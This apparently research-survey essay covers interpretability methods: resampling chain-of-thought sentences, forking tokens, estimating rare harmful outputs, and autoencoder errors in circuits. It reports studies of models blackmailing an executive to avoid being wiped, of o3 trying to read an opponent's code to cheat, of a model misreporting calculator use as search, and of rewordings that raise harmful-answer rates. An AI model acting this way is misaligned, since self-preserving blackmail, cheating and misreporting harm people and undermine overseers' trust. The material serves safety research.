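A sentence in a model's reasoning can predict the answer without having much effect on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model screen job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already made rejection nearly certain.

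The counts of 55 and 30 are only estimates. With 100 continuations on each side, the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 13 points either way. With 20 on each side, it would be about 30 points, so the same percentages would be compatible with no effect. Halving the margin takes four times as many continuations. Someone who tests 100 sentences that make no difference should expect about five to look significant by chance.

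### Forking tokens

Early work applied the method to single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-3.5's answers to questions from seven tasks for "forking tokens", where a different choice leads to a very different outcome. At each token, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. This used about a million tokens per answer.

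One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the model wrote "Mia", its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. Some forks were less obvious. In a word problem about electricity use, the most common final answer was $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the next token was an opening bracket or "by".

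The share of answers with at least one abrupt change ranged from none in a simple coin-flipping puzzle to 63% in a task about joining the last letters of names. However, 30 continuations leave a lot of sampling error. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using up to 1,000 continuations for each alternative. The outcome probabilities then changed smoothly over most of the text, with sharp jumps at a few tokens. With 20 continuations, it was hard to tell by eye which jumps were real. The error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws. The sharp jumps were therefore real, but much of the apparent sensitivity to the other tokens was sampling error. The study tested only multiple-choice questions with fairly short answers.

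### How an early draw settles a late answer

Suppose the example model continues "The evidence is" with "strong" 70% of the time and "mixed" 30% of the time. After "strong", 4% of continuations end in "no", compared with 80% after "mixed". Overall, about 27% end in "no", the same figure as before (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.268).

A sampler that lays the probabilities along a line picks "strong" if its random number is 0.69 and "mixed" if it is 0.71. That difference moves the probability of "no" from 4% to 80%, because the model continues from whichever word the sampler picked. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues compare this with a person who means to say "hotel" and says "hole" by mistake. A language model might change the rest of the story to fit the wrong word, which a person is unlikely to do.

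Explaining this run therefore requires both noise and mechanism. As with a one-word answer, the noise explains only which word came up, and the network's computation explains why that word made "no" so much more likely. In a model whose later reasoning did not depend on that word, the same draw would have changed only the wording.

The effects of all the steps in a run, positive and negative, must also sum to the total change in the probability of its outcome. A run that ends in "no" starts with a 27% probability of that answer and finishes at 100%, so its effects total 73 points. In the example, "mixed" accounts for 53 of those points, and later draws account for most of the rest.

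Small risks can add up even when no single token is likely to redirect the answer. If each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of being replaced by one that would redirect it, the chance that none of them is replaced this way is 22%. For GPT-3.5, the 2024 study estimated that the average chance of finishing without such a diversion was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

### What drives a decision to blackmail?

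Macar and colleagues used resampling to test whether a reason a model writes down affects what it does. They adapted a scenario published by Anthropic in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning often includes lines such as "My primary goal is survival."

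The researchers tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the resulting actions into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the same idea may reappear a few lines later. The sentence then seems unimportant even when the idea matters. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again wherever a similar sentence reappeared. They call the number of rounds needed to remove an idea its resilience. They then measured the effect of removing the idea using only continuations in which it never came back.

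Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. They had little effect on the outcome, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes/no decision near 50%, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Sampling noise tends to inflate this measure, so too few continuations are unlikely to explain the small values. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects.

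The result for plans is less convincing than the one for self-preservation. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever turned the model away from it, so keeping only those continuations selects for the absence of blackmail as well as removing the sentence. This is less of a problem for the self-preservation result, since the models blackmailed at nearly the same rate without self-preservation statements.

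The threat of being wiped may still have influenced the model. The emails about the wipe are in the prompt for every continuation, with or without the sentence about survival. If the network responds to them directly, that response affects both sets of continuations, so comparing them won't reveal it. Macar and colleagues accept that their measures can't establish what happens inside the models. Changing the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex would be a better test of whether the threat matters.

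### Edited text and resampled text

Other researchers had studied chains of thought by inserting handwritten sentences into them. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern, and took these from three sources: people, other models, and the same model in a different context. For the resampled version, they let the model continue from the insertion point many times and picked a sentence that expressed the intended idea.

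The first three kinds of insertion mostly had effects near zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. In the blackmail scenario, the model's text continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of resampled ones. However, similar shares immediately changed the model's plan (64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of resampled ones), so most of the resampled sentences' advantage must have come later in the text.

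A handwritten sentence that has no effect is weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter, because the model might have responded to the same idea in words it was likely to produce at that point.

Replacing steps can also show how much of a chain of thought is unnecessary. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced each step with an alternative, generated the rest, and dropped the step if the answer was still usually right. On school-level maths problems, one version of the method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

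### When there is no fork

A search for the sentence that decided a model's answer can fail because no single sentence did. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the opening sentences of each chain, a few more each time, into a prompt without the hint.

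Transplanting more of the chain made the model give the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have slightly changed many choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

Unlike the random diversions that accumulate in GPT-3.5's answers, which push runs in different directions, the hint pushes them in the same direction. Any one chain still depends on its random draws, but explaining the bias across many chains requires a mechanism.

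### Is the branching point simply random?

Gerson and Aditya applied the method to actions instead of sentences. They had OpenAI's o3 play a large version of noughts and crosses against a strong opponent, where it could cheat or give up points for a hint. In the runs they resampled, an early attempt to read the opponent's source code made cheating more likely, even though it failed and gave o3 no useful information. They resampled only four runs, with 20 continuations on each side of every action, and describe the evidence as moderate.

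Before this point, o3's actions were practically identical from run to run. Gerson and Aditya ask whether the branching is random or something on a finer scale explains it. Both may be true. o3 also writes reasoning between its actions, so two runs with the same actions may already contain different text. Outsiders see only summaries of this reasoning. At the first token where two runs differ, random sampling caused the difference, assuming the arithmetic was the same in both. But random sampling can't explain why trying to read the code made cheating more likely.

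A run that cheated need not have intended to from the start. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a counterexample in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks what the number was. If the temperature is 0 until the last reply, every run reaches that reply with the same text and therefore the same internal state. If one run then answers 7 and another answers 3, they can't be reporting different numbers chosen earlier. Any explanation the model then gives for choosing 7 is produced after the 7 is already part of the text.

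### From the text to the activations

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of these forks inside the network. They tried to steer a small Llama model towards a chosen answer by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. In a problem about the profit on a book, steering towards the right answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss", the word that also changed the resampled outcomes. After that, steering almost stopped working.

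They also trained a probe, a simple formula that extracts information from activations, to predict the distribution of Llama's final answers. Its error was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with those of another model, Gemma, processing the same text. This suggests that Llama's activations contain information about its likely answers that is hard to get from the text alone, although Gemma's smaller size may also explain some of the gap. Each experiment covered at most ten problems.

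*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could predict whether two reasoning models would use a tool, such as a search function, before they wrote any reasoning. Steering the models along the probe's direction reversed up to 79% of decisions in one setting but only about a tenth in another, and steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a model that was asked for "Baby Shark" but had no way to play music set the volume to 100.

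This early signal is the same on every run of a prompt, so a probe can't use it to predict the outcome of later draws. At most, the probe can measure how likely the model is to use a tool on that prompt.

Internal signals can also help researchers decide where to resample. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) used entropy, which is high when the next token is uncertain, and found that cutting the text at the largest jumps in entropy produced more varied conclusions than cutting it at the smallest. But a model can be uncertain about wording after its answer is settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead tracked changes in the answer the model favoured, measured either from its activations or by inserting a request for its final answer. One of these signals was the best guide to where resampled outcomes changed, ahead of entropy, in all eight combinations of model and test.

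Resampling does not identify the computation that gives a piece of text its effect. In the example, the sentence about small studies raised the probability of "no" by 25 points. Attention heads might have carried the information about sample size forward, or any critical remark might have had the same effect. Resampling would give 25 points in either case. Rewording the sentence could help distinguish these possibilities, but finding the components responsible requires experiments on the activations.

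A fork is a good place to start those experiments. Two texts differ only in their last word, yet the one ending in "strong" leads to "no" 4% of the time and the one ending in "mixed" 80% of the time. A researcher can copy activations from one run into the other, a few components at a time, and see which components change the probability of "no".

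## Is a very rare output a fluke?

Resampling works well for an answer as common as the example model's "no", which has a probability of 27%. But suppose a model usually refuses a certain request and gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 runs. A hundred continuations would almost certainly all be refusals. If a user does get the instructions, the company might call it a fluke. The company would be right about that draw, because the model would have refused with nearly any other seed.

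Chance doesn't explain the rate of a very rare output, which comes from the forward passes just as the 27% does. The probability of an exact text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and one forward pass over the finished text gives all of them. If every token in a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the passage will come up about once in 38,000 runs. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this method to measure how likely models are to reproduce passages from books, without generating the passages. The rate of dangerous instructions is harder to calculate because they can be worded in countless ways, and the rate is the sum of the probabilities of every wording. Nobody can work out that sum in full, but the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings determine it before anyone draws a sample.

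### What a clean test can miss

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs on average, a tester who stops after 1,000 runs will miss the problem about nine times in ten. A million uses will still produce about 100 harmful answers, give or take 10. If $n$ runs produce no harmful answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about $3/n$, because a rate of $3/n$ would leave a 5% chance of seeing none. After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3%, or 30 times the true rate. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

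A single harmful answer is also weak evidence about the rate of harmful answers. If 10,000 runs produce one, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without trying to trick them. With one answer per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

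Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if no answers were harmful. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge makes mistakes less often than that, at least on answers like Olmo's.

### Estimating a rate too low to sample

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these rates with fewer samples. They altered each model's activations to make refusals less likely, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The estimate is

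$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of samples, $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times less probable under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each of which counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 runs would probably contain none.

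The estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate far below 1 in 10,000, and some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Earlier work looked for rare inputs instead of rare draws. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens to models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would get the highest logit. The temperature was 0, so only the inputs were random. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said the distinction between random inputs and random draws makes little difference, since one can treat a sampler's random bits as part of the input.

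Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input to find the true rates of output tokens, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have missed the target token. Two of the methods used importance sampling, which drew input tokens more often if they raised the target token's logit.

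Another method recorded the network's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each set into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. In principle, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, and some of these may produce the target token even if none of the real inputs did. The resulting estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombining activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in recombining activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output. That may be infeasible if, for example, the model computes a cryptographic hash, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Hilton's group has since turned to theory, including a conjecture called the matching sampling principle.

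Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave exactly zero. Recombining activations tended to overestimate, because the two parts were uncorrelated but not independent. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would know in practice.

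Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million can become six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. Each step starts from the activations that came closest to the target in the step before. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the best older one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombining activations could do better, because its errors were overestimates.

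Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a similar series of steps to study excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method needs only prompts and replies, and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. But it builds the prompts from random numbers, so they caution that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

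### Forecasting from the riskiest questions in a small test

A company about to release a model also needs to know what will happen with questions that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each question in a small test, then used the ten highest values to predict the worst case in a much larger set. They assumed that

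$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the probability that only the riskiest 1 in $n$ questions reach, and the test data determine the constants $c$ and $k$.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the rare output, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, the riskiest question in 100,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. Researchers could therefore predict this risk from a test of 1,000 questions, even if none of those questions had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

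Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, using generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

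Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording. Angell and colleagues later replaced this proxy with their own estimates. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they could predict the highest risks among the rest fairly accurately.

These forecasts assume that future questions will resemble the test questions. To make the two more alike, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new OpenAI models answer messages from real ChatGPT conversations. They then compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting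 how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator but present this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, apparently mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations, the same chance that the tester who stopped after 1,000 runs had of seeing a failure.

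### Removing improbable tokens

Many services prevent the sampler from choosing very improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The sampler then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic says that it typically uses a $p$ of 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude to avoid nonsensical outputs.

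Suppose the dangerous instructions always begin with "Sure", which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the first token, while the tokens that begin refusals share the remaining probability. Top-p sampling at 0.99 removes "Sure", and the rate of harmful answers drops to zero. But it doesn't change the logit the network assigns to "Sure", and the network would still continue with the instructions if "Sure" were already in the text. If rewording the request raised the probability of "Sure" to 2%, the sampler could pick it again.

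The same rate could come from four choices in a row with a probability of 10% each. Top-p sampling at 0.99 can't remove any of these, because the tokens ranked above a 10% token have a total probability of at most 90%. It also scales up the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, which could make the harmful answer slightly more common. Truncation therefore removes outputs that depend on a very improbable token, but not those that are rare because they need several fairly ordinary choices in a row.

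### Can a rate be too low to need an explanation?

Some rare outputs may need no separate explanation, since the softmax function gives every token some probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a model's probabilities as the true distribution of language mixed with a little "smoothing", which gives some probability to words that don't belong. If smoothing spread 1% of the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, each token would get 1 in 5 million. A Thai word that appeared in English answers at about that rate would need no further explanation.

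Even stray words can have a specific cause. In August 2025, some Claude users got Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic traced the characters to a faulty server configuration that sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Two other bugs were affecting answers around the same time, and the three together looked like random degradation.

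Smoothing also can't explain a page of coherent instructions. Three particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5 million, would come up about once in 10²⁰ runs. The first token may be a lucky draw, but for the whole page to appear once in 10,000 runs, the network must assign a substantial probability to most of the page's tokens once the answer is under way.

Even a very low rate of harm matters because companies run their models on an enormous scale. Angell and colleagues point out that if people use a model a million times a day and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, there will be one harmful answer a day on average. But the scale of use doesn't show that there is a mechanism to find, because the rate could still be the sum of thousands of small effects with no short description.

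The case for seeking an explanation is stronger when users deliberately look for the rare answer. Someone who repeats the request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the instructions, rising to 95% after 30,000 attempts. Rewording the request can be much faster. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. This is an extreme case picked from many, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. The sampler works the same way for every wording, so the difference in probability must come from the forward passes, which a researcher can compare to look for the cause.

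A rate can also be low because a reliable mechanism rarely gets the input that triggers it. In his talk, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, then behaves completely differently. Tests with today's documents might never trigger the change, but it would happen every time once the date arrived. So it matters whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is spread evenly over prompts or comes from a few prompts on which the model nearly always fails.

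Average scores for circuits could easily miss either kind of failure. A circuit that always refused would give the same kind of answer as the full model in 9,999 of 10,000 runs, but it would lack everything that makes the dangerous answer possible.

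## What is in the part of a behaviour that a circuit leaves out?

In the yes/no example, the best available circuit leaves 0.4 of the logit gap unexplained. Researchers can now isolate such remainders in real models and study what they contain.

### Features plus an error

An activation is a list of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the list as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed list of numbers, ideally one that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce activations closely while using only a few features at a time. It never quite succeeds, so there is always something left over:

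$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the list for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is that feature's strength (zero for nearly all features), and $e(x)$ is the error term.

A small autoencoder error can have a large effect on the network's output. Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 0.5), and the autoencoder represents it with the feature (1, 1, 0) at strength 2 and the feature (1, 0, 0) at strength 1. These add up to (3, 2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.5), or about 2% of the activation by squared length. If the network then computes the gap between "yes" and "no" as 0.2 times the activation's first number plus 0.8 times its third, the features contribute 0.6 to the gap and the error contributes 0.4.

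A transcoder also uses features, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it can replace that step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features. About 235 of them were active on each token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7%. For their 18-layer test model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%.

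The error term is a deterministic function of the input, because the activation and the features' strengths are both computed from the text. So, unlike the sampler's noise, it can't explain why the same text led to "yes" in one run and "no" in another.

### How much of the influence runs through features?

Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams, called attribution graphs, have nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The researchers give each graph two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or the prompt rather than errors, with more influential nodes given more weight. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt only through features.

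For one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder gave a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer gave 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because losses build up along a chain. If 80% of every node's input comes from features, researchers can trace 64% of the influence back through two steps but only 41% through four. Cross-layer features shorten the chains, which probably accounts for much of their advantage. Neither score measures faithfulness, because both count an influence the same way whether it raises or lowers the output, so a replacement score of 0.61 doesn't mean that features produce 61% of a logit gap.

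Some graphs leave much more unexplained. When the researchers gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had led to the refusal.

The error nodes make up any difference between a graph and the original model, so a match between the two is no evidence that the graph has the right mechanism. To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the version with features and fixed errors. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

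In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, and they know the method well and chose the prompts themselves, so it's hard to say what it would be for ordinary use. They also caution that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

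### What fixed attention leaves out

The graphs also omit what causes the attention patterns, and error nodes don't represent this omission. An attention head's pattern determines how much information the head takes from each earlier position in the text. Ameisen and colleagues held these patterns fixed at their values on the original prompt, so the graphs show what information a head carried, but not why it took that information from one position rather than another.

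The part a circuit leaves out can be the most important part of the computation. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model answers B. The original graph correctly traced this answer to the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model selected which letter to copy.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap. A head's pattern depends on a score for each pair of positions, which the network computes by multiplying their activations together. Writing each activation as features plus an error splits the score into a sum of terms, many of which pair a feature at one position with a feature at the other. In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on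 the text of option B. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option could change the model's answer. However, error nodes still hid how the model had used the question to recognise 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues also studied how a model answers a yes/no question about whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads responded when the stated property fitted the object, and others when it clashed. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph with fixed attention could have had a completeness score near 1 and still left out this matching of property to object.

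### What the error term contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, did much of the early work on the errors themselves. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tried to predict the errors with a linear formula, which adds up the activation's numbers after multiplying each by a fixed weight. On activations held back for testing, the formula typically predicted about half of the variation in the error vector (15% to 72%, depending on the autoencoder) and over 90% of the variation in its size (70% to 95%).

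The error is a function of the activation, so some formula must predict it perfectly. Engels and colleagues were surprised by how well such a simple formula worked. Its success suggests that much of the error consists of ordinary features that the autoencoder has not learned.

Larger autoencoders learn more features, and the linearly predictable part of the error shrinks. In the middle layers, though, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features stayed about the same. Larger autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the nonlinear error alone, these reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. When they put reconstructed activations back into the model, the nonlinear error worsened the model's predictions in proportion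 to its size. They could reduce this error by using features from earlier layers, so some of it has structure that an autoencoder at a single layer misses.

The error also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in activations than general-purpose ones, and a linear formula could predict less of the remaining error. A general-purpose autoencoder has to cover every subject with a limited number of features, so part of its error may come from features it lacks.

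Autoencoders can also introduce errors. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied small models whose autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features, such as 16 out of 32,768, and set the rest to zero. A slight change in the scores can push one feature out of the top 16 and bring in another. Removing a single feature changed which features the autoencoder selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs are computed as if this selection stayed the same.

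Li corrected the graphs by reselecting the features after each change. On one pair of layers, this cut the typical error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction. But on a test of verb agreement, the corrected graphs were worse at predicting the model's output, because features entering or leaving the selection implied a bigger change in the activation than the network had made. The features and the error must add up to the real activation, so the error must have moved in the opposite direction to cancel the excess. That part of the error comes from the autoencoder's cut-off, not from a mechanism in the network.

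### Does the error matter to the network?

Engels and colleagues recount a disagreement about how much harm the errors do. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions worsened the model's predictions more than random changes of the same size did. This suggested that autoencoders were systematically missing something important. Later that year, Stefan Heimersheim and colleagues found that the difference disappeared when the changes used for comparison followed the direction from one real activation to another instead of a completely random direction.

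The toy activation shows why the choice of comparison matters. An error of 0.5 changes the logit gap by 0.4 if it is in the third number, but has no effect on the gap if it is in the second. A random direction may consist largely of changes that don't affect the output, whereas the difference between two real activations is more likely to involve numbers that do. The later result weakens the claim that the errors are unusually harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from the main stream of activations severely disrupts a model, and concludes that the interpretable part of a circuit depends on a remainder nobody has interpreted.

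### Circuits that work on only some prompts

The missing 0.4 might be an average over prompts on which the circuit's performance varies widely. In a sentence that begins "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girls". One circuit for this kind of verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B has about 1,000 nodes and an average faithfulness of 0.53 on prompts where the model clearly favours the right verb form. The circuit works well on about half of these prompts and fails almost completely on the rest, so hardly any have a faithfulness close to the average.

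The same circuit's average faithfulness over all prompts is 0.83, but this is misleading because a few prompts get extreme scores. When the model is unsure of the verb, it may do hardly better than the fully ablated network, which brings the denominator in the faithfulness formula close to zero.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits change from prompt to prompt. They used five models and six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Each circuit contained the 10% of units that seemed to matter most on that prompt. For each task, they then built a single circuit from the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits.

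The task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt when the units were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Circuits made of the larger units were therefore much more consistent, though hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of neurons that probably serve general purposes.

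For circuits of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. These circuits were specific to their tasks, even though few of the neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Circuits of autoencoder features gave similar results in a test on one model, so using features doesn't seem to provide both consistency and specificity.

Li and Subramani saw the same contrast with a second method of ranking units, but the two methods often picked different units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Some of the apparent variation between prompts may therefore be error in the rankings. Still, a circuit made of the units that most prompts share will leave out a neuron that matters on one prompt in twenty, even though that neuron is part of the mechanism on that prompt.

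### One task, several mechanisms

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that a high faithfulness score does not mean that a circuit is a single mechanism. The paper used two tasks that a Llama model handles differently, addition and remembering which object was in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task, which is worse than no circuit. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition.

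They then searched for one circuit using an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. About 28% of its connections appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. The search had largely merged two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the scores.

A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing details such as the grammar or the number of people in a sentence. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others, comparing 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task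 but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

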